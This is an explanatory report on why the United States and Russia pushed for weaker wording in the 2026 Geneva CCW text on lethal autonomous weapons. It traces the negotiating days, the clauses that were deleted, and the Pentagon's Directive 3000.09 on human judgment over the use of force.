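# Why the United States and Russia both opposed strict rules on autonomous weapons in 2026

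## What were governments negotiating in Geneva?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms. In September 2026 the treaty's 128 parties agreed on a text that describes autonomous weapons and sets out what people should do to keep their use lawful. The United States and Russia both insisted on weaker wording before accepting the text (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Both also oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is sufficient (Le Poidevin, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Reuters, 2026).

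### The weapons

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that waits over an area until a target appears. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) explains in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that either an operator on the ground or automated sensors on board can find the target. A munition that circles until its own sensors detect an enemy radar, then dives at it, is an autonomous weapon because the person who launched it did not choose that radar. A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper also has nobody on board, but it is not an autonomous weapon because a crew on the ground flies it by video link and decides when it fires and at what.

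Software that only recommends targets does not fire weapons itself. It may pick out objects in a video feed for a soldier, who then decides what to do about them. *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (Burkhalter, 2026) noted that the United States has reportedly used AI to identify targets in the Middle East. That does not rule out human control. A person still formally makes the choice, though a hurried officer may approve whatever the software proposes. This is a form of automation bias, which states were asked to guard against in the Geneva drafts.

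An autonomous weapon does not need AI. Once armed, a landmine is set off by a trigger mechanism, and nobody chooses the particular victim. Armed forces have also long used defensive systems that shoot down incoming munitions. The Dutch peace organisation PAX pointed out in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that these are fairly easy to supervise, because the user is on the spot and the system reacts only to simple shapes in the sky. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervisor. The ICRC worries that militaries have begun to loosen those limits, while swarms and AI-assisted targeting make the weapons harder to contain.

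Paragraph 25 of the September text formally defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal result, without its operator intervening. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador who chaired the talks, read an explanation into the record on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He added that soldiers who send a weapon against a particular formation they have identified have determined the targets themselves, but that a weapon is autonomous if they give it only a class of objects to look for and it selects which ones to strike.

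The definition leaves unclear which components count as part of a weapon. Earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated", whereas the final wording has them "operating together". In den Bosch held that the meaning was the same, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari doubted it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A modern force may link many sensors, computers and launchers, and which of them finds, checks or strikes a target can change from one attack to the next. Sari argued that, on a literal reading, an asset that is not a weapon could count as part of one because it might feed data into an attack. If so, the same program could be an advisory tool when an officer acts on its output and a component of an autonomous weapon when a launcher does.

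### The convention and the consensus rule

The CCW entered into force in December 1983. Its rules on specific weapons are in separate protocols, and a state must accept at least two of them to join, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. The protocols cover mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, explosive remnants of war, and weapons that injure with very small fragments. In March 2025, UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties to the convention itself, 111 to the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 to the one on explosive remnants.

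A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that consented to it, so Washington and Moscow could stay out. They could also block its adoption, because the CCW takes decisions by consensus.

Any party may propose a new protocol at any time under Article 8 of the convention, but a single objection can block negotiations because the CCW adopts decisions by consensus. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, 70 of them CCW parties by Human Rights Watch's count. A year earlier, Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 70 parties are a majority of the CCW's 128, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule.

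So a government that wants no new rules needs no allies, and it seldom has to block anything openly, because delegates who know that one refusal can undo three years of work will give up strong wording to prevent it. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, a text in favour of a treaty, describes this as a small group of states abusing the forum's rules. In den Bosch took a kinder view. He told the committee preparing the next conference that "consensus necessarily requires accommodation" and that every delegation felt it had made hard concessions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

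The leverage extends to procedure. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that when the final session opened on 31 August 2026, the Russian delegate agreed to confirm the rules of procedure on the understanding that the existing approach to non-governmental organisations would continue. He warned that this agreement would lapse if any of them made accusations against a state party, and the Chair took note and moved on.

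A country that blocks agreement in the CCW cannot stop the others from negotiating elsewhere. In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW reached no agreement. They could do so without American or Russian consent, but the treaty would not bind either country.

### The mandate and the rolling text

The talks took place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all the CCW's parties. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties decided to set up the group after three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. It has been working since 2017, and its reports also require consensus.

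In 2023 the parties gave the group a mandate, which ended in September 2026, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument is any formal agreement between states, whether a treaty or a political declaration. Elements are parts that could later go into one, such as a definition or a list of prohibitions. Because the mandate left the nature of the instrument open, governments that wanted a treaty could work on the same paragraphs as governments that would never sign one. When he opened the last session, in den Bosch told the delegates to deliver what the mandate asked, "Nothing less, but also nothing more."

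The group met formally for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026, with informal consultations in between. During the second session of 2024, In den Bosch presented a draft he had assembled from the states' own proposals. He revised it repeatedly during the talks, hence the name "rolling text". Small changes in wording could alter which systems the text covered. In November 2024, the definition covered systems that "identify and/or select" a target and engage it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, uses "identify, select, and engage", so a system now had to do all three.

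The December version opened with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any delegation could reopen an agreed paragraph. A delegation could also hold its objections until the final week, when the group had 30 hours of meeting time left and no time for another round. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. On the evening of 4 September, In den Bosch stopped the clock so that the meeting could run past its deadline, and it ended in the early hours of the next day.

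The drafts followed what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war and regulates the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended a treaty of this kind in 2023 and asked states to conclude it by 2026. The prohibitions in the December 2025 draft covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that could not be used lawfully for some other reason. They also covered any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

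For the remaining weapons, the draft listed measures that states "should" take. They should limit the types of target, the area and length of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. They should also make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, for instance through machine learning in mid-flight, and that someone can switch it off in time or it can disable itself. Further paragraphs covered testing, training, legal reviews and accountability.

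The ICRC accepted this as a starting point but thought it did too little. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It feared that the text would otherwise "merely restate" the law. That is a fair criticism of the first tier as drafted, because a weapon that no army can use lawfully is already illegal to use.

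### Law, judgment and control

Three principles of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, recur throughout the Geneva texts. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The principle of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps, such as checking what a target is, to avoid or minimize civilian harm.

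States agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and in the December draft they accepted that its duties fall on states and individuals, not on machines. A person therefore has to make these assessments. A pilot can make them at the moment of firing, but whoever launches the radar-hunting munition has to make them before anyone has seen the target.

This is why the delegates spent so long on the terms "human judgment" and "human control." Human judgment is a person's decision about using force, which may be made before launch and need not include any power to intervene later. Human control is the ability of people to direct, limit or stop the weapon's use of force. An officer who studies an area, concludes that the only radars in it belong to the enemy, and launches the munition has exercised judgment. If the munition can search only that area, and only for twenty minutes, the officer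 also has some control, all of it fixed in advance. If the officer can also watch the approach and call off the dive, control lasts until the strike. Requiring control up to the moment of attack would therefore rule out a weapon that nobody can recall, which a requirement for judgment alone would allow.

States disagree about how much control over autonomous weapons is necessary and whether the law already requires it. They had agreed by 2023 that some control is necessary, when the GGE's report accepted that compliance with the law depends on it (ICRC submission to the Secretary-General). The rolling text later required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" without specifying how much of either. On 1 September 2026, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked delegates to put "human" before both nouns, in a statement published as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental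 Experts* (2026). Without the second "human", the phrase could, read literally, allow control by a computer. By contrast, Türkiye's delegate said before accepting the final text that nothing in it should require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### Why a non-binding text mattered

Even if every state had agreed to the September text, it would not have been legally binding. A protocol is a treaty, so a state that consents to it and then breaks it violates international law. Guidelines only set out what states think they ought to do, and a government that ignores them faces political consequences at most. Some paragraphs of the September text contain the word "must", but Türkiye stated on the record that it understood these to reflect duties each state already had.

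The text mattered because it could become the basis for a treaty. The GGE recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which normally meets every five years, consider and endorse the elements and then decide on the group's future work, again by consensus. The Review Conference can also open negotiations on a protocol, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it did not do so in November 2026. If negotiations do begin, delegates will probably start from the elements, and any state that wants a deleted phrase restored will have to persuade the states that had it removed. The ICRC urged governments to treat the draft as a baseline so that three years of compromises would not be wasted. Türkiye, by contrast, told the group that its work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

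## What did the two delegations change in September 2026?

On Thursday 3 September 2026, the draft before the delegates still contained most of the wording that the United States and Russia disliked. By early Saturday, much of it was gone. Human Rights Watch says the deletions included references to the design and development of autonomous weapons, a reference to ethical considerations, and the technical terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text's scope also narrowed from all of international law to international humanitarian law alone. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Other governments had also asked for several of the same cuts.

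The UN broadcast the week's plenary meetings and publishes automatic transcripts of them. The transcripts are unofficial and contain many errors, but they give a fair picture of who asked for what until Thursday. The hardest bargaining took place in private on Friday. Outsiders know about it only from unnamed diplomats, campaigners, and a Washington Post article of 26 September that several other outlets retold.

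### Monday to Wednesday: the requests

In den Bosch, the Chair, had tried to settle the wording over the summer. According to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting, he sent out a revised rolling text on 5 June and placed it in a draft final report on 7 July. On 11 August he added suggestions, which the parties discussed informally on three separate days later that month, so they were probably familiar with most of the draft by September.

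The group spent Monday and Tuesday on the definition of an autonomous weapon and on the paragraphs about the law and human involvement. On Tuesday Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, arguing that anything less would undo their progress. The delegates discussed the definition informally that evening, and In den Bosch reported the next morning that they had made "only some progress".

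On Wednesday he opened the other paragraphs for discussion, and delegations spent the morning requesting changes, according to the United Nations transcript. The Philippine delegate saw two camps. One thought international humanitarian law was enough to govern autonomous weapons, while the other thought such complex weapons needed further guardrails. The United States and Russia were both in the first camp, but they had different complaints.

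The American delegate objected mainly on legal grounds, arguing that several paragraphs misstated IHL or exceeded the group's mandate, and offered new wording for most of them. Under one paragraph, states were to prevent and suppress violations of international law. The delegate said that no state has to suppress violations by other states, and wanted the paragraph to make that clear. Under another, states "must" have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting suspected violations. The United States regarded this as good practice but not a legal duty, and asked for "should" instead.

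Russia asked the group to delete the paragraph on internal mechanisms. Its delegate called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in the internal affairs of states and likened the word "must" to a dictate. Russia also wanted to make a list of measures, such as training and guidance, voluntary by writing that states "may" adopt them. Pakistan's delegate saw no problem, because the paragraph on investigations did not prescribe a particular procedure or institution and let each state build its own.

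Other governments had similar objections. China backed a change from "must" to "should" in four paragraphs and credited the idea to Russia, the United States, Türkiye and Israel. South Korea, which could already accept nearly all of the draft, found several of the American and Russian comments helpful and asked to see the American wording on the screen. But Ireland's delegate complained that some speakers had reduced nearly every paragraph to the bare minimum that IHL requires, although IHL was "a floor, not a ceiling".

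Russia also asked In den Bosch to add wording that the group had agreed on by consensus in 2019. It lists risks that states must consider when they design, develop, test and deploy autonomous weapons, including civilian casualties, loss of control over the system and acquisition by terrorists. The Russian delegate called this wording extremely important. Because it mentions design and development, Russia evidently did not oppose every reference to them.

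### Thursday: the Chair's revised draft

In den Bosch circulated a new version of the report on Thursday morning and explained the changes, according to the meeting's United Nations transcript. His largest concession was to drop a paragraph that barred states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Russia, Israel and Türkiye had asked him to delete it. South Korea, Canada, France, India and Sweden had wanted it softened or had wanted exceptions, such as letting a country build a few of these weapons to develop defences against them. The American delegate had not mentioned the paragraph on Wednesday morning.

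The Chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He therefore cut the paragraph and left the subject to possible future negotiations. This was a substantial loss for treaty supporters, because the paragraph dealt with unlawful weapons before anyone had used them. But the Chair made the cut himself, openly, a day before the closed session.

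Several smaller changes followed requests the two governments had made on Wednesday. The United States had objected to a clause on how the law applies regardless of the technology, because mines and incendiary weapons have special rules. In den Bosch removed the reference to technology and gave the same reason. The American delegate had also argued that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and had proposed that states ensure its effects "can be understood". The new draft used that wording. To meet Russia's complaint, In den Bosch shortened the paragraph on internal mechanisms to what he called its essence, without dictating or interfering in internal matters.

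Because many delegations cared about the terms "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable", he kept them and added an explanation of what they meant in this context. He also kept the paragraph on design and development, but reworded it to make clearer what it did and did not cover.

Several delegations called the result a "landing zone", meaning a text that everyone might accept. Brazil said the draft had already reached that point. Canada could accept it as it stood, and South Korea could generally accept it. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss of the paragraph on manufacture and transfer but were willing to go on. Belgium's delegate said that "the only way to build from here is up," and Switzerland warned that any further deletion or dilution would jeopardize the whole package.

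Russia called the draft another step in the right direction. It still wanted some fine-tuning and had not had time to study the new wording, but its delegate promised to help the Chair finish. The United States applied three tests from the Swiss statement: whether the text was legally sound, whether it kept the two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations, and whether it gave a robust enough basis for the next stage. The American delegate was largely satisfied on the second and third tests, and called the remaining work on legal accuracy "really a technical exercise". In den Bosch, also a lawyer, agreed that they had to get the law right but warned against excessive zeal.

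On Wednesday, the United States had signalled that it wanted more than the small corrections these statements suggested. It had said that it could not accept some of the paragraphs as drafted and that consensus depended on resolving its concerns. In its view, presenting something as law when it was not law was an error, and one way to correct an error is to delete it, so a "technical exercise" could remove a good deal of substance.

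In den Bosch planned to go through most of the draft, paragraph by paragraph, on Thursday afternoon. He reserved the four paragraphs on the law and human control for an informal session in the evening because delegations had told him they belonged together.

### Friday: diplomatic approaches and a closed room

On Friday afternoon, three diplomats doubted that there would be any agreement, according to Le Poidevin (2026) in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, a Reuters report carried by Defense News. A majority of the countries present supported the draft, but two diplomatic sources said the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. One of them thought the chance to reach an agreement was disappearing. Another feared that delegates would run out of time or have to drop provisions they had discussed for years.

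Human judgment and control was still in dispute, as was the word "lethality". China, Israel, Russia and the United States had already insisted in 2025 on keeping "lethal" in the definition, according to the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The definition the group adopted refers to a lethal result.

Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States had meanwhile formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus. That is plausible, because Washington could have blocked the text alone but could amend it only by persuading others. The requests also put pressure on the defenders of Thursday's draft, since each government that Washington won over left them more isolated. Le Poidevin's report does not name the six countries or mention any similar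 effort by Moscow.

The last public meeting was short. In den Bosch read out his understanding of the definition, and Türkiye's delegate immediately put the country's reservations on the record because there would be no chance to do so at adoption. The Chair then asked the parties to meet again in Room 3 at half past seven. The United Nations recording of this meeting once ran for three hours and 14 minutes, but the public version now runs for nine minutes.

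The fullest account of what followed is the Washington Post's, which cited documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the closed talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relayed the Post's report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, almost twice as many as many other countries had. Counting back 15 hours from the early hours of Saturday leads to Friday morning, so the figure must cover the whole day's bargaining, not just the evening in Room 3.

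According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), the Post described the changes as coming so fast that they left smaller delegations "dizzied". InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) translates a remark by one of the newspaper's sources about death by a thousand paper cuts. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the United Nations did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

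Other sources support parts of this account. Reuters had reported late American and Russian deletions during the talks, and Austria complained publicly the following week about last-minute changes by a few delegations. But the people the Post quoted by name, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch and Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, work for organisations that want a treaty, and observers were not in the room. Coyle's description of the American team as "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy" is her interpretation of its purpose. The relayed versions of the story also treat the two delegations as a pair, so it is unclear from them which delegation proposed which cut, or whether a third government proposed some of the cuts and the two supported them.

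### The deletions, clause by clause

Delegates' requests in open session on Wednesday help fill that gap. The table lists them alongside the Chair's account of his Thursday draft and the published descriptions of the adopted text.

| Clause | Objections in open session, 2 September | Chair's draft, 3 September | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable | Russia, United States, China, Israel, India and United Arab Emirates, to differing degrees | Present, with added explanation | Absent |
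| States should take the elements into account in design and development | United States, Russia and Israel | Present, reworded | Absent |
| Ethical considerations | Canada | No deletion announced | Absent |
| International law beyond IHL | Israel | Partly reworded | Narrower |
| Human review of targets identified by AI | None that morning | No deletion announced | Absent, on the Washington Post's account alone |
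| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Russia, Israel and Türkiye for deletion; others for softer wording | Absent | Absent |
| Human judgment and control | Left to informal talks that evening | Present, reworded | Present |

#### Predictable, reliable, explainable, traceable

The radar-hunting munition is predictable if the officer who launches it can tell beforehand what kind of object it will attack, and reliable if it behaves that way every time. It is traceable if, after it mistakenly attacks a civilian airport's radar, investigators can reconstruct what its sensors picked up and what its software did with the signal. It is explainable if somebody can say why it identified that radar as an enemy one.

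Pakistan's delegate argued for the clause on Wednesday. Under the draft, people were to decide from a weapon's anticipated effects whether an attack would be lawful. They can do that only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable and reliable. The draft also called for individual accountability and investigations, which fail if nobody can find out afterwards what the weapon did and why. The ICRC called the four terms "bridging concepts" between the law and the machine. Italy's delegate added that explainability helps developers find and correct bias in a system.

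The critics wanted different things. Russia complained that nobody had defined predictability, traceability or explainability. It offered to help define them and said it would find it hard to accept the terms without definitions. India was ready to work on "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about the other terms, which do not come from IHL and whose consequences for weapon design it could not foresee. Israel's position was similar. China cited national sovereignty and asked the group to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable". The American delegate had serious concerns about the clause but proposed a replacement under which states would test the "reliability" of their weapons.

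A compromise seemed possible. France and Türkiye suggested adding "adequately", because no one can guarantee the behaviour of a system that learns. Australia's delegate backed a similar qualifier in the afternoon, according to another United Nations transcript. South Korea proposed moving the four terms into a separate paragraph that would only encourage states to pursue them.

Instead, all four terms were removed. The United States, China, India and Israel had not asked for that much in open session, where each was willing to keep at least a reference to reliability. Either the delegates failed to agree on a qualifier and dropped the clause to save the rest of the text, or a delegation hardened its position on Friday. The Washington Post attributes the removal of "predictable" and "reliable" to the American and Russian delegations. Nothing published so far explains why they would have insisted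 on removing a word that the United States had itself proposed two days earlier.

Part of the idea survived. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the adopted measures rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". The American delegate had proposed this wording on Wednesday. It does not mention consistent behaviour or a record that investigators could follow afterwards.

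#### Design and development

The last paragraph of the draft asked states to take all the elements into account in the design, development and use of autonomous weapons. In practice, a company writing targeting software in peacetime would have had to consider limits on targets and the officer's ability to switch the weapon off. Without the paragraph, the elements apply mainly to the armed forces that use the finished weapon, when it may be too late to add a control that the designers left out.

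Public evidence shows that both governments asked on Wednesday for this paragraph to be deleted. Russia argued that it repeated the paragraph on legal reviews, the checks states make on whether a new weapon is lawful. The United States found it unclear what states were being asked to do. It also feared that telling them merely to take the elements "into account" would weaken those that are already binding law. Israel raised a similar objection and pointed out that some of the elements make sense only at certain stages, since there is little point in a legal review once the weapon is in use. Belgium had offered to add a caveat that distinguished between the stages, which would have answered Israel's point and perhaps the American one, but the paragraph was deleted anyway.

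The text kept its paragraph on legal reviews. The United States had wanted "must" removed from that paragraph, but on Friday evening Türkiye's delegate still listed it among those containing the word.

#### Ethical considerations

The draft mentioned ethical considerations in a paragraph about how armed forces operate autonomous weapons. This would have required commanders to ask whether an attack was right as well as lawful. Many opponents of these weapons object on ethical grounds that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even when the law permits it.

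On Wednesday Canada, which usually has little in common with Russia in these talks, objected to the reference to ethics. Its delegate said that IHL does not oblige anyone to weigh ethics when operating a weapon, and that including an undefined idea would blur the line between law and policy. Canada preferred to delete the reference but offered to move it to a paragraph on guidance and instructions, where it would have carried less legal weight. The next day Canada accepted the Chair's draft unchanged. The Washington Post's sources attribute the final removal to the United States and Russia. This is consistent with Canada's earlier objection, since others could have taken up its argument after it dropped the demand.

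#### International law and IHL

Besides IHL, international law includes human rights law, international criminal law and the rules on when a state may use force. On Wednesday, Bangladesh's delegate described all of these as parts of a single structure that holds individuals responsible for grave crimes. A text tied to IHL alone covers less of, for example, the rights of someone an autonomous weapon kills outside a battlefield.

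Israel asked for the narrower wording in several paragraphs. Canada suggested compromise wording for one of them, "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict". A similar phrase appears in the preamble of the CCW, and on Thursday In den Bosch said that he had aligned one of the paragraphs on the law with the preamble. The following week he described the adopted text as requiring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch describes the result as limited to IHL. These descriptions may not conflict, because many lawyers use the two expressions for much the same body of law. The sequence suggests that part of the narrowing was a compromise the Chair made on Thursday, and that the closed session at most completed it.

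#### Human review of AI-identified targets

The Washington Post reported that the two delegations also removed a provision requiring people to check military targets identified by AI before an attack. This sounds like the most serious of the reported deletions, but it has the weakest support. Human Rights Watch did not include it in its published list, although the organisation followed the talks closely and had good reason to do so.

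The description also seems inconsistent with the rest of the draft. A strict duty to check every target before a strike would have banned autonomous weapons altogether, but the draft was meant to regulate most of them. The provision may have been narrower, for example requiring an officer to check lists of targets that software draws up before anyone launches a weapon. In that case, the deletion would matter most for the AI-assisted targeting that the American armed forces already practise. Coyle told the Post that the changes could let machines "make life‑and‑death decisions without human control", but the surviving text gives some reason to doubt this.

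#### Control and human judgment

The adopted text still requires control and human judgment. Human Rights Watch lists this requirement among the text's positive elements, along with the definition and the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. In den Bosch added that the text specifies how people exercise control and judgment and which measures support them. The text also covers responsibility and accountability.

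Washington had sought flexibility on this point, according to *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. The American delegation had already proposed its own wording in March. The order of the words "human judgement and control" also seems to have changed, since Türkiye's delegate spoke of "control and human judgment" on Friday and the Chair used the same order the week after. If the adopted text does too, "human" can no longer be read as applying to "control", which widens the loophole that Docherty had asked the delegates to close.

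The prohibitions seem to have changed in a similar way. On Wednesday they began with "it is prohibited", and the Russian delegate asked for "must not" instead. By Friday Türkiye was counting those paragraphs among the ones that used "must". The two phrases mean almost the same in everyday English, but Switzerland had warned against the change because "it is prohibited" came from existing treaties, including CCW protocols. Anyone who later wants to turn the elements into a protocol will have to argue for the treaty language again.

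### A "monumental result" or a diluted one?

The first reactions came before the text was public. On Saturday the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced "positive news from Geneva", according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Van Rooijen told Reuters it was a shame to see three years of work "substantially diluted in the last hours". She thought both the definition and the measures to protect civilians had been weakened. She blamed the United States, Russia and their allies, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In the same report, Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, also named India and Israel as main opponents of negotiations.

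Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but also a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. In den Bosch called the set of elements "a monumental result" when he presented it the following week. He was comparing it with the situation when he took over, when the group had no agreed description of the weapons it was discussing. By September 2026 all 128 parties had accepted one, along with a requirement of control and human judgment. The campaigners were comparing the adopted text with the draft of two days earlier, which most delegations had been ready to accept. Each also had an interest in how the result was judged, since he had spent three years trying to reach consensus and they wanted governments to go on to a treaty.

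Austria's delegate, who had sat through the negotiations and also wanted a treaty, took a middle position. The delegate called the outcome "quite below our expectations" and said important paragraphs had been lost, but did not name the governments behind the last-minute changes. Still, the delegate called the remaining common understanding "no minor feat", and Austria wanted to begin negotiating a protocol on that basis in November. Russia, speaking earlier in the same meeting, also welcomed the report and hoped the Review Conference would endorse it, but asked for a new mandate that would keep the group as a forum for discussion.

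## What does American doctrine say about human judgment?

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive's main requirement is that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each strike. It contains counterparts to several of the clauses that were dropped from the Geneva text in September 2026, so the United States was resisting international rules similar to some it already applies to its own armed forces.

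The directive is an internal order, which the Defense Department can rewrite without asking Congress. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the directive binds only that department. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and no government-wide policy covers policing or border control.

### What counts as autonomous

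The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can stop still meets this definition if it can select and attack targets on its own. The Pentagon calls such a weapon "operator-supervised".

In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the targets and software may do nearly everything else, such as tracking and ranking them, timing the shot and steering the missile. The operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole model of tank. In den Bosch made almost the same distinction on 4 September when he explained the GGE's definition. The radar-hunting munition is therefore autonomous if an officer sends it after any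 enemy radar in an area, but semi-autonomous if the officer picks one radar and launches the munition so that its sensor will probably find only that one.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets to an officer probably falls outside it because it is not a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also calls for updated definitions, but within the existing framework.

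### How much judgment is appropriate?

The directive's main sentence requires engineers to design weapons that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment. The glossary defines terms as ordinary as "operator" but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is broader than manual control and does not require it. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The standard does not require a "human in the loop", someone who must approve each attack beforehand. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports.

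Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the Pentagon's recognition that human judgment is valuable but criticized it for keeping the ambiguity of the 2012 directive in the new version. The United States had defended the vagueness in a working paper on human-machine interaction that it gave the GGE in August 2018, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and kind of fighting. The argument has some merit. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, whereas an officer planning a strike near a village may have hours, and a rule written for one would suit the other badly. But a flexible standard could still set a minimum, and without one the Pentagon decides case by case whether it has met its own test.

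Other provisions narrow the range of possible answers. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from its operator. Its interface must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Much of this is human control as the term is used in Geneva, because it lets people limit or stop a weapon. But the Pentagon does not require that an operator be able to intervene in every attack, because it treats operator-supervised weapons as only one type of autonomous weapon.

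### Testing, approval and exemptions

Under the directive, the armed forces have to check a weapon's hardware and software and then test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If a weapon uses AI, they also have to confirm that its algorithms can be quickly reprogrammed with new data. After later changes, they test again to make sure critical safety features still work.

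The Pentagon wants to reduce the probability of failures to an acceptable level while carrying out missions. The glossary adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces put them into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

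At the first review, the officials verify that the design allows for appropriate judgment, limits the time and area of an attack, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they want a completed legal review and evidence that the weapon, its interface and its operators' training work as intended. If the algorithms, mission, operating environment or set of targets change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

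Four kinds of system need no senior review, although they still go through the ordinary process for approving weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target only objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets;
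- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

American policy therefore requires senior approval for a munition that searches for radars by itself and for an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, but not for a supervised gun that shoots down incoming rockets. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but under American policy three officials could approve one.

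The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver applies only to the review and its criteria, though critics of the directive sometimes treat it as an escape from the whole policy. The judgment standard, the testing rules and a separate requirement for legal reviews stay in force. Section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 deals with notification of these waivers, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the section as enacted.

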